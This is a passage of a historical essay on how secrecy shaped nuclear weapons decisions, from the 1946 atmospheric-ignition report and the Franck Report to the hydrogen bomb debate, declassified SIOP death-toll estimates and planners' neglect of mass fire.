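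At every temperature, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, to a factor of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. But heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material. Even then, once the reaction had spread a few hundred metres, electrons would have lost enough energy to passing light to stop it. The three physicists still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and they had little experimental data.

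Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, told a Senate committee that a nuclear bomb seemed "extremely unlikely" to ignite the atmosphere, as Time reported. The public couldn't read the reasoning until much later. The 1946 report on the risk stayed classified until 1973, according to Philip Ball in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023). In the meantime, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had agreed to go ahead only if the odds of destroying the world were below three in a million. Bethe called the figure nonsense because, he said, ignition was impossible. Secrecy may have helped the story spread, but it wasn't the only cause, since another physicist revived the alarm in 1975, two years after the report's release.

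The Manhattan Project physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but Ord doubts that their level of confidence was justified. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield about 5 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7 was inert. An error of that size would have eliminated the narrowest safety margin in the 1946 report on atmospheric ignition, though only at a temperature no bomb could produce in a large enough volume of air. Ord suggests that the project could have had a separate team of physicists redo the analysis and a "red team" argue against going ahead. The project could have done both without telling outsiders, so secrecy explains the lack of public input better than it explains the limited checking.

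### The scientists' warnings of 1945

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes how Arthur Compton then briefed scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, and how seven of them, led by James Franck, formed their own committee.

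Ten days later, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) had finished a secret report, *The Franck Report*. In it, they described themselves as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because the basic physics was common knowledge and Soviet scientists had understood its implications by 1940. They guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

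The Franck Report argued that only an international agreement could bring lasting safety, and that a surprise atomic attack on a city would make other countries less willing to trust the nation proposing one. It recommended that the United States instead demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It also doubted that Americans would approve of using the bomb on a city if they understood its effects, since polls had found them opposed to using poison gas even if it would shorten the war.

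Franck took the report to Washington. A panel of four senior physicists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration seemed likely to end the war, and on 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision. In July Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, tried to reach Truman directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) began with "discoveries of which the people of the United States are not aware", and 69 colleagues signed it with him. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before Hiroshima. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, blames General Groves for the delay and says that the petition stayed classified until the early 1960s.

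Manhattan Project censors altered the Franck Report before its public release in May 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the two versions. Some cuts hid technical information, such as American interest in thorium, but others were purely political. The censors removed a warning that using the bomb against Japan might destroy the chance of an international agreement, and they inked over one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein deciphered it only in 2014. As far as he can tell, it says that other nations might come to regard the United States as "a nascent Germany".

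These political cuts fit Weber's account of official secrecy better than the defenders' account, because by 1946 those sentences contained nothing a foreign government could have used to build a weapon. It is unclear whether an informed public would have stopped the bombing. In a Gallup poll taken in August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of it. But they were judging something that had already happened and seemed to have ended the war, whereas Franck wanted to give them a choice beforehand.

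### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Commission's intelligence staff, among others.

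The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. An ordinary atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a heavier form. Designers could then make the bomb more powerful by adding more deuterium, which is cheap, and only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its size. The members expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and able to devastate hundreds of square miles, and therefore to be useful mainly for killing civilians. None of them endorsed a high-priority programme to develop it.

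They disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon, and attached two statements.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage, and they worried that the radioactivity from even a few such bombs might have global effects. They also argued that building one would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviet Union did attack with a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with the atomic bombs it already had.

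The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language but made their advice conditional. They wrote that the hydrogen bomb's existence was "a danger to humanity as a whole" because its destructiveness had no limit. They wanted Truman to tell the world that starting a programme to build it was wrong, and to invite other nations to pledge not to build it. They thought a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test.

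Both statements are early examples of macrosecuritization, since they present humanity as under threat. Yet the people who signed them did not oppose all nuclear weapons. In the same report, they recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and intensifying work on battlefield atomic weapons.

The committee also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. The statement would explain how much destruction the weapon would cause, that nobody could develop it without test explosions, and that it had no known peaceful use. It would leave out the ignition mechanism and the role of tritium. This was a practical way to separate what citizens needed to know to judge the weapon from what an engineer needed to know to build it, but the government didn't issue the statement.

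### Who took part

The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb. They told Truman that the question could not be "finally resolved within the Commission", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman referred the question to three men: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. Some military officers, laboratory scientists and diplomats also knew of the question, as did the members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

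The legislators' involvement complicates the critics' case, because the Joint Committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed hard for the weapon. But they were poorly placed to judge the argument that existing bombs were enough. *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021) cites a transcript of a Joint Committee meeting showing that, as late as 1951, the Defense Department was refusing to tell the committee how many bombs there were.

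Almost everyone else was left out of the argument over the Super. That October a House committee heard 36 current and former officials testify about the place of atomic weapons in national defence, while the argument went on elsewhere. In November Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, mentioned the new weapon on a television programme about secrecy, and Truman responded by ordering tighter secrecy.

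On 31 January 1950 Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal brought Truman their recommendation to proceed with work on the hydrogen bomb, though Lilienthal had serious doubts about it. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and approved. The meeting took about seven minutes. He announced the decision the same day in a short statement that gave none of the General Advisory Committee's objections, and the government kept most of that committee's report classified until 1974.

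Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, read the report after its release. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged that the advice Truman rejected had been basically correct.

 

It is much less clear that openness would have changed Truman's mind. As early as 1945 Teller had told Fermi that if the bomb was possible, scientists could only delay it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Falcone's view that the American public wanted the bomb also suggests that openness would not have changed the decision. But secrecy ruled out the experiment that Fermi and Rabi proposed. Nobody asked the Soviet government for a pledge, so how it would have answered is unknown.

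### Arguing after the decision

Truman's announcement started a debate that might have taken place beforehand. In the March 1950 issue of *Scientific American*, the physicist Louis Ridenour condemned the "bankruptcy of our secrecy policy". Bethe's article, which the Atomic Energy Commission censored, followed in April.

The historian Alfred McCoy, writing in *Scientific American*, says the Commission first tried to stop publication and then settled for what the publisher, Gerard Piel, called "ritual deletions". These came to four technical paragraphs, according to MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish*. Piel feared that someone would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy, so he took it to the *New York Times* himself, and it became front-page news.

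The censors left Bethe's main argument intact. *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, the version published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Bethe, 1950), explains the weapon's effects with simple arithmetic. The radius of severe blast damage grows with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful as Hiroshima's would flatten buildings for ten miles instead of one. The reach of the heat grows with the square root, so the same bomb could burn people to death 20 miles away. Bethe thought that a country that won a war with such weapons would lose the values it was fighting for, but he acknowledged that the decision he was writing about "has been made".

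The Commission ordered its own scientists not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb. This order may have restricted the debate more than the burning of the magazines. Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported that the Commission withdrew the wording but apparently not the order. Bethe spent several pages correcting mistakes in the newspapers, but the people best able to make such corrections had reason to keep quiet.

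### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges mostly concerned his past ties to communists, but also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in 1954 the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned him about the secret advice of 1949. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed an exchange in which Robb asked whether the statement Oppenheimer had signed said that a super bomb "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer agreed that it did.

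He also read aloud from Fermi and Rabi's statement and remarked that it surely had no security value. The Commission published the transcript that June, more than four years after Truman's decision. Americans therefore first read the warning about humanity as a whole in the record of a proceeding against one of the committee's members.

The Commission voted four to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, a decision that the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided in 2022. Other scientists might have taken the vote as a warning, since an adviser who loses a clearance also loses access to the evidence and the people who decide. But dissent alone did not end careers. Rabi had signed the more strongly worded statement, and he kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. The Commission's majority also denied that it had relied on Oppenheimer's advice about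 the hydrogen bomb, although the board that heard the case had called his conduct on the subject disturbing. Historians can't count the advisers who decided to say less afterwards, because such decisions rarely leave a record.

### Britain and Israel

On 8 January 1947, Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five other ministers decided to build an atomic bomb. They met as an ad hoc committee called GEN 163 and did not tell the full cabinet. Attlee left out Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the two economic ministers who had objected a few months earlier to the cost of a plant for making bomb material. Parliament learned of the project in May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned in reply to an arranged question that Britain was developing atomic weapons. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to find that Attlee had spent nearly £100 million on the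 project without Parliament noticing.

Keeping the decision from Dalton and Cripps did not help hide it from Moscow, but it spared Attlee an argument about money. In that respect, the British case supports the critics more clearly than the hydrogen bomb case does.

Later events support them less. In July 1954 Churchill asked his full cabinet whether Britain should build a hydrogen bomb, and in February 1955 the government announced the programme in a published defence paper. Parliament debated it two years before the first test, the Labour leadership supported it, and Britain built that bomb too.

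Israel has gone further than Britain by never officially confirming that it has nuclear weapons. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament in December 1960 that the reactor at Dimona was for peaceful purposes. Most historians think Israel had assembled its first devices by 1967. In 1969 Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding with President Richard Nixon, under which Israel would neither test nor declare a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to give up the programme. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs and details to a British newspaper in 1986 and spent 18 years in prison.

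Israel's policy of not acknowledging its nuclear weapons, known as opacity, no longer hides them from anyone. Its defenders say that an undeclared arsenal puts less pressure on neighbouring governments to build their own. This argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on anyone being deceived. Avner Cohen, the leading historian of the programme, argues in *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010) that the policy has harmed Israeli democracy. Military censors make journalists attribute statements about the arsenal to foreign sources, and citizens have never properly debated who controls the weapons or when a government might use them.

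### An open debate that failed

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Acheson, then its second-ranking official, for a plan to control atomic energy internationally. Lilienthal led the consultants who did most of the work, and Oppenheimer was the main scientist among them. The department published their plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, in March, within two weeks of its completion.

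The consultants thought that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear programmes, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make explosives. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Inspectors would then not have to guess what a dangerous平 national plant was for, because having one would be a violation. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and eventually give up its bombs.

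Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all atomic bombs first. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because it could not work without Soviet consent.

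Belief in an "atomic secret" made the American terms worse. Many politicians thought of the bomb as a formula that the United States owned and could keep, and Groves expected the Soviet Union to need as long as twenty years. Anyone who accepted Franck's estimate of three or four years would have seen the monopoly as a bargaining chip quickly losing its value. But during the talks, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred sharing even industrial nuclear information with other countries until Congress was satisfied with the safeguards. The staged plan also asked the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had its bombs.

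An earlier and possibly better chance came in 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it. Churchill refused. Ord points out that telling Stalin would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets.

Rivalry would probably have defeated the plan anyway. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and there is little sign that he would have let foreigners own Soviet mines and run Soviet plants. The secrecy of his own state was a bigger obstacle than anything Congress passed, because any serious system of control would have required him to give up much of it. Further public discussion did not help either. In November 1949 the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) carried a draft from scientists at the Brookhaven laboratory who still thought the Acheson–Lilienthal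 proposals sound but criticised their government for presenting them as take-it-or-leave-it terms.

### Inferring causes from cases

Minutes and memoranda can show whether an argument reached the person deciding, as well as whom officials shut out. Szilard's petition did not reach Truman in time, but an opponent of the hydrogen bomb was in the room to argue against it.

Comparing these cases helps a little with the harder question of whether a wider circle would have chosen differently. Britain built the atomic bomb after a secret decision and the hydrogen bomb after an open debate, and the United States failed to get international control despite publishing its plan. Both comparisons suggest that secrecy mattered less than rivalry, but both are imperfect. Britain already had atomic bombs by 1955, and if Rendall is right about technological lock-in, the open debate came too late to show what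 openness could have done at the start. The 1946 debate was open in the United States but not in the Soviet Union.

The choice of cases also biases the answer, because all the weapons programmes described here produced a bomb. Sweden never built one, although its supreme commander called publicly for nuclear weapons in 1954. Swedes argued about them for years while the government put off a decision and its scientists quietly continued related research. Sweden gave up the option in 1968 by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The reasons included cost, the expectation that the United States would help if the Soviet Union attacked, and public opposition, particularly among women in the governing party. The Swedish case shows that open debate can accompany restraint, but because other factors also favoured restraint, it can't show how much the debate contributed.

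## Declassified war plans and their estimates of the dead

The General Advisory Committee warned in 1949 that the hydrogen bomb endangered humanity, but it did not estimate how many people a war would kill. Within ten years American officials were making such estimates regularly and classifying nearly all of them. Historians have since obtained enough of them to work out roughly what presidents and generals thought a nuclear war would do.

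### A single plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the American plan for general nuclear war. President Eisenhower approved the first version, SIOP-62, at the end of 1960, and it took effect in April 1961. Until then, the armed services and regional commanders had planned their own nuclear strikes and often aimed at the same places. SIOP-62 combined their bombers, missiles and submarines in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, the forces on high alert would have delivered 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. If the United States had struck first with all its forces ready, it would have used more than 3,200 weapons.

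A planning staff at Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska wrote the plan. The staff's director, General Thomas Power, also commanded the bombers and land-based missiles that would carry out most of it. Officials created a category, Extremely Sensitive Information, to keep the number of readers small. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had only a few weeks to review the first plan. The Archive thinks it possible that no civilian official has ever seen a complete SIOP, as opposed to a briefing about one. As far as the Archive knows, the name first appeared in the press in December 1973.

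### From a list of targets to a death toll

Planners first grouped nearby installations and chose a point to aim at for each group. William Burr, who directs the Archive's nuclear research, reports in *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories* (Burr, 2007) that SIOP-62 had 1,043 of these points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. Planners then assigned weapons to each point until they were confident of destroying the targets there. By the Archive's reconstruction of the rules, they wanted a 90 per cent chance of severely damaging a nuclear base, and the same chance of wrecking half the industrial floor space in a city. Under these rules, a city like Nagasaki, which one 22-kiloton bomb had devastated in 1945, needed three 80-kiloton weapons.

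Technical articles and Pentagon calculations from the 1970s show how an analyst could use such a list to estimate deaths. An article by the physicists Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner, which appears in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), gives a rule of thumb for blast. The pressure in pounds per square inch, at a distance of *r* kilometres from an explosion of *W* kilotons, is about 1.6 × *W*^(2/3) / *r*². For a one-megaton bomb, the pressure falls to 5 pounds per square inch about 5.7 kilometres away, so a circle of roughly 100 square kilometres is exposed to at least that pressure. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, half a million live inside that circle. The analyst estimates what share of them would die at each pressure, then does the same for every other bomb.

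Estimating deaths from fallout takes more guesswork. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil, which comes down radioactive over hundreds of miles. In *Limited Nuclear War*, the physicists Drell and von Hippel (1976) describe how Pentagon analysts made the estimate. The analysts assumed a wind, drew the plume, calculated the dose a person would receive outdoors, and divided it by a "protection factor" for the person's shelter. An ordinary house has a factor of 3, so someone who would get 1,350 rems (a unit of radiation dose) outdoors gets 450 in the house, enough to kill about half of those exposed. In a public shelter with a factor of 50, the same person gets 27 rems and survives.

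Neither calculation includes deaths from fire or from a changed climate. Both depend heavily on analysts' assumptions about where people are when the bombs explode.

### The main estimates

Between 1957 and 1963, a secret group of senior military and intelligence officials, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, briefed the president each year on an imaginary nuclear war. Summaries of its reports appear in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). The Joint Chiefs made another estimate in June 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union were close to a confrontation over Berlin. In 1967, several agencies jointly compared the two countries' vulnerability.

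| Estimate | Scenario | Deaths | Left out of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961, then American retaliation | 50 million of 179 million Americans; 196 million of 952 million people in the Soviet bloc and China | Deaths in the bloc after 30 days; allied and neutral countries |
| Joint Chiefs, June 1961 | American attack with the full SIOP-62 force | 108 million of 217 million people in the Soviet Union; 104 million of 650 million in China | Deaths from Soviet retaliation; most neighbouring countries |
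| Interagency comparison, 1967 | Soviet first strike | 48 million Americans in 1964, 91 million by 1968 | All other countries |
| Interagency comparison, 1967 | American retaliation against Soviet cities | 77 million Soviet citizens in 1964, 81 million in 1967 | All other countries |

The 1958 report assumed that the United States would strike every city in the bloc with more than 25,000 people. It nevertheless concluded that "the balance of strength" afterwards would favour the United States. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the report projected that 234 Soviet missile warheads would land on America in 1961, when the Soviet Union actually had about 10 missiles that could reach it. The estimated American death toll was therefore probably too high for that year, even if the report underestimated the effects of each weapon.

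Unredacted, the Archive's blog, describes the Berlin paper, which the Joint Chiefs wrote to answer questions from Dean Acheson, by then a White House adviser. Even the smaller alert force would have killed 80 million Soviet citizens. A war over Berlin would also have killed people in China, because SIOP-62 targeted China whether or not it was fighting. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected to this when he saw the plan. Another 2.6 million people would have died in Poland, where the Soviet Union had air defences.

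The Berlin paper estimated 212 million Soviet and Chinese deaths. It also included the Joint Chiefs' calculation that an American first strike would severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. The Joint Chiefs had good reason to hide that calculation from Moscow during a crisis, but much less reason to hide the death estimate from Americans, at least once the crisis was over. Both figures stayed secret until 2011.

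By 1967, new Soviet missiles had nearly doubled the estimated American death toll, while the estimated Soviet toll had barely risen during the 1960s because the United States already had a large force in 1964 (Burr 2023). In 1969, analysts who made another estimate for arms control talks admitted that it was too low because it counted only deaths from blast. The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) describes such underestimates as a regular feature of the secret studies.

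### Ellsberg's 600 million

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, reported a much higher figure. In 1961 he was advising the Pentagon on its war plans as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls drafting a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in President Kennedy's name, asking how many people their plans would kill in the Soviet Union and China. He suspected nobody had worked out the answer, and hoped that embarrassing the Chiefs would make the plans easier to change.

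They answered within about a week with a graph showing 275 million deaths in the first hours, rising to 325 million after six months. Ellsberg then drafted a second question about the rest of the world. The reply added about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, up to 100 million from fallout in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral neighbouring countries such as Finland, Austria and India. The total was roughly 600 million deaths, all caused by American weapons.

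Nobody has found either reply. Burr thinks they may yet turn up, because the National Archives still has unprocessed Pentagon records from the early 1960s.

Most of the difference between 600 million and 212 million comes from geography, since the lower figure covers only the Soviet Union and China. Ellsberg's figure for those two countries is 325 million, and it has some independent support. Fred Kaplan, then a doctoral student, read navy files on SIOP-62 in 1981, before the navy reclassified them. According to the National Security Archive, he found that the full attack would have killed 285 million Russians and Chinese and injured 40 million more. These numbers add up to 325 million, which may be a coincidence or may mean that the Joint Chiefs expected the injured to die within six months. A longer time limit and a fuller count of fallout deaths would each explain part of the remaining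 gap.

Ellsberg is the only source for the other 300 million deaths. His figure for Eastern Europe would mean the death of nearly all of the roughly 100 million people in the Soviet Union's European allies, yet in the Berlin paper the Joint Chiefs expected to kill fewer than one Pole in ten. The two estimates can't both be complete, and the Berlin paper may have left out most deaths from fallout. According to an official history of SIOP-62, radiation from the attack would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' own limits. This makes huge losses outside the target countries plausible but doesn't confirm Ellsberg's total.

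### The 800,000

In 1974 Congress had a chance to check one of the Pentagon's estimates. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger wanted the president to be able to answer a small nuclear attack by striking military targets instead of cities. He argued that such a war would be less likely to escalate, and that an enemy would be more likely to believe the threat to fight it. In March he told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet attack limited to military targets might kill "hundreds of thousands" of civilians, whereas an all-out war would kill tens or hundreds of millions.

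Several senators doubted it, and Clifford Case of New Jersey asked for the basis of the calculation. Schlesinger came back in September with a computer estimate that about 800,000 people would die if the Soviet Union exploded a one-megaton warhead over each of the 1,054 American missile silos. He concluded that nobody could dismiss limited nuclear attacks on the ground that they would cause massive civilian deaths.

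The senators asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions, to review the work. Its panel included Drell and reported in February 1975 that the numbers were "substantially too low". The panel also noticed that the imaginary Soviet planners did not seem to be trying very hard to destroy the silos, and it asked how many would survive. The Pentagon recalculated and reported new results in July. Drell and von Hippel compare the assumptions:

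| | September 1974 | July 1975, lighter attack | July 1975, heavier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads per silo | One of 1 megaton | Two of 550 kilotons | Two of 3 megatons |
| Where they explode | In the air | One in the air, one at the surface | One in the air, one at the surface |
| Shelter | About 60 per cent of people reach the best shelter nearby | Protection factors 25 per cent lower | Protection factors 25 per cent lower |
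| Winds | Typical of August | Typical of March | Typical of March |
| Deaths | 0.8 million | 5.6 million | 18.3 million |
| Silos destroyed | Not reported | 42 per cent | 80 per cent |

The lighter attack modelled in 1975 used only about 10 per cent more explosive power than the one modelled in 1974, but its estimated death toll was seven times as high. Most of the increase must therefore have come from the other assumptions. When the Pentagon varied these assumptions, it found that exploding the warheads at the surface could quadruple deaths from fallout, that March winds tripled the casualties of one attack compared with June winds, and that halving everyone's protection raised deaths by more than half. Analysts had also assumed that people would stay in their shelters for 30 days, though the country had made few preparations for that.

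A broader attack, on bomber and submarine bases as well as the silos, would have killed an estimated 16.3 million people. Drell and von Hippel concluded that a Soviet attack could cause few deaths only if it accomplished little. Drell calculated that the attack Schlesinger described would have destroyed well under half the silos. Even the heaviest attack on the silos would have left the United States with more than 200 silo-based missiles, as well as its submarines and bombers. The 800,000 figure was therefore for an attack that Soviet leaders had little reason to order.

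Outsiders could challenge the Pentagon's low estimate of deaths because the government had published the basic physics of nuclear explosions in 1957. They lacked only the Pentagon's assumptions, which they got because the senators insisted. In a letter reprinted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, Case and another senator wrote that the review had led to "substantially improved analyses" in the Pentagon. That supports the claim that secrecy leaves insiders less well informed. But some analysts may have known better all along, and the low figure may have suited a secretary who was arguing for a policy.

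The disclosure did no obvious harm to security. Soviet planners learned how many silos the Pentagon expected to survive an attack, which probably gave them one more reason not to attack. The policy remained in dispute after the new numbers came out. The Pentagon went on developing more accurate weapons for use against silos, and Drell and von Hippel were still arguing against them in November 1976.

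### Publishing the range

The revised totals still left out later cancers and the collapse of food supplies and medical care. The panel had recommended a fuller study, and the Office of Technology Assessment published one in 1979. Part of that study was based on a review of estimates by the Pentagon, the arms control agency and the intelligence agencies. The review stayed classified, but the office published a summary of its results.

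The agencies estimated that an attack on American missile silos alone would kill 1 to 10 per cent of the population. An attack on military and economic targets across the country would kill 35 to 77 per cent if people stayed where they were, or roughly 80 to 170 million Americans. They estimated that American retaliation against the same kinds of target would kill 20 to 40 per cent of the Soviet population. The summary explained which assumptions about shelter, evacuation and height of explosion produced each end of a range, but gave no best estimate.

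This was a workable compromise because readers could see how many deaths officials expected and why the experts disagreed, without getting a list of targets. The wide ranges also helped to explain the trouble in 1974, since a secretary of defense could mislead the Senate with accurate numbers by reporting only the low end.

### What presidents did with the numbers

The estimates did affect the officials who saw them in secret. When officials briefed Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in 1955 on what hydrogen bombs would do, he didn't believe them and had to be briefed again. Eisenhower heard the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's report in November 1958 and said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. He asked for a study of which targets would best deter the Soviet Union.

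A few staff members did the work so secretly that even the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who belonged to the subcommittee, did not know about it. They recommended a mixture of military and urban targets whose destruction would cause casualties among more than 35 per cent of the Soviet population and 15 per cent of the Chinese. Their study became the basis of SIOP-62. Eisenhower had asked for something short of "100 per cent pulverization". He said the plan he got frightened the devil out of him, but he approved it.

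Kennedy had his first briefing from the subcommittee in July 1961. It may have been after this meeting that he remarked to his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race." He ordered the 44 people present not to disclose even the subject, but the story leaked to a magazine, so only 11 attended the following year. In 1962 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against building a force that could strike first because he calculated that 100 surviving Soviet missiles could still kill about 50 million Americans. Kennedy accepted his advice. After the subcommittee's 1963 report found that neither side could escape terrible damage even by striking first, Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a stalemate.

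Richard Nixon wanted alternatives to an enormous attack, partly because of the estimated deaths, and in 1974 he ordered the Pentagon to prepare smaller options. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan both told planners to reduce civilian casualties. Yet Burr finds that even the smaller options still required large numbers of weapons into the 1980s. Civilian officials did not get planners to write options that might kill far fewer people until the late 1980s.

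The estimates of the dead led presidents to want different plans long before the plans changed. Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, blamed the Strategic Air Command, which he thought planned excessive destruction to justify more forces and a larger budget. As a naval officer, he was hardly neutral. But presidents did depend on the planning staff for the details, and secrecy left them few people outside the military who could tell them whether their orders had made any difference, a problem Weber would have recognised. Presidents were also afraid of the Soviet Union, and might have kept very destructive plans even with better advice.

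### What is still secret

As of 2007, officials had not declassified any version of the SIOP. By 2014, they had not released any of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's annual reports in full, and the National Security Archive needed more than 12 years of requests and appeals to get the summaries. The Pentagon has refused to release some estimates from the 1960s and 1970s.

Almost nothing is available from the 1980s or later. The History News Network reports one exception. Papers for Reagan's first full briefing on the war plans, in February 1982, predicted up to 80 million American losses from a Soviet attack. In response to orders from Carter and Reagan, planners also wrote studies of how to reduce civilian deaths, but these are still classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had any effect.

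Burr could not establish in 2023 whether the government still makes such estimates. In 2013 the Obama administration began applying the laws of war to nuclear targeting, including the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. Officials would seem to need some idea of how many civilians would die to apply that rule. The public has not seen any current figures. If planners have none, a president considering a nuclear strike may know less about its likely death toll than Eisenhower did in 1958.

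## How military planners left out fire and nuclear winter

The secret estimates of deaths in a nuclear war made little allowance for fire, and the war plans behind them made none, although fire had burned out the centre of Hiroshima. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a historian at Stanford University, asked how American planners became so good at predicting blast damage while ignoring fire for half a century. She worked from interviews, archives, unclassified reports and documents she obtained under freedom of information law, some jointly with the National Security Archive. She concluded that the omission had little to do with anyone deciding to hide the danger.

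### How a mass fire works

A mass fire burns over a whole area at once, whereas most large fires advance along a front. The physicist Theodore Postol, whose work Eden relied on, explained the process in a public paper, *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (Postol, 1986).

Within about a second of the explosion, light from the fireball sets fire to curtains, paper and furniture across a city. The blast wave arrives seconds later and may blow out some of the flames, but it also breaks gas pipes, overturns stoves, and lets in air by smashing windows and walls. The fires heat an enormous volume of air, which rises. The pressure at ground level falls, cooler air rushes in from all sides, and this wind makes the fires burn harder and heat still more air. In calculations that Postol cites, the average air temperature in the burning area exceeds the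 boiling point of water, even in a sprawling American city with little to burn per acre. Shelters may not help, because carbon monoxide seeps in and the rubble above can stay hot for days.

Fire matters more as bombs get bigger because the reach of heat grows with the square root of a bomb's power and the reach of blast only with the cube root, as Bethe explained in 1950. A bomb ten times as powerful exposes about 4.6 times as much area to a given blast pressure, but up to ten times as much to a given amount of heat.

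In *City on Fire*, Eden (2004) describes what would happen if a 300-kiloton bomb, about 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, exploded 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. At National Airport, 1.6 miles away, the flash would be more than 3,000 times brighter than a desert sun at noon, and aircraft tyres would catch fire. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would engulf everything within about 3.5 to 4.6 miles of the Pentagon, an area of roughly 40 to 65 square miles.

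On Postol's figures, the fire would cover at least two to three times the area in which blast would crush wooden houses. A one-megaton bomb produces a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch, enough to crush a wooden house, out to about 4 miles. By the cube-root rule, a 300-kiloton bomb does so out to 4 × 0.3^(1/3), or about 2.7 miles, a circle of about 22 square miles. That assumes a burst height that favours blast, and at 1,500 feet the circle would be smaller. Weaker blast would reach further, but many of the buildings it left standing would then burn.

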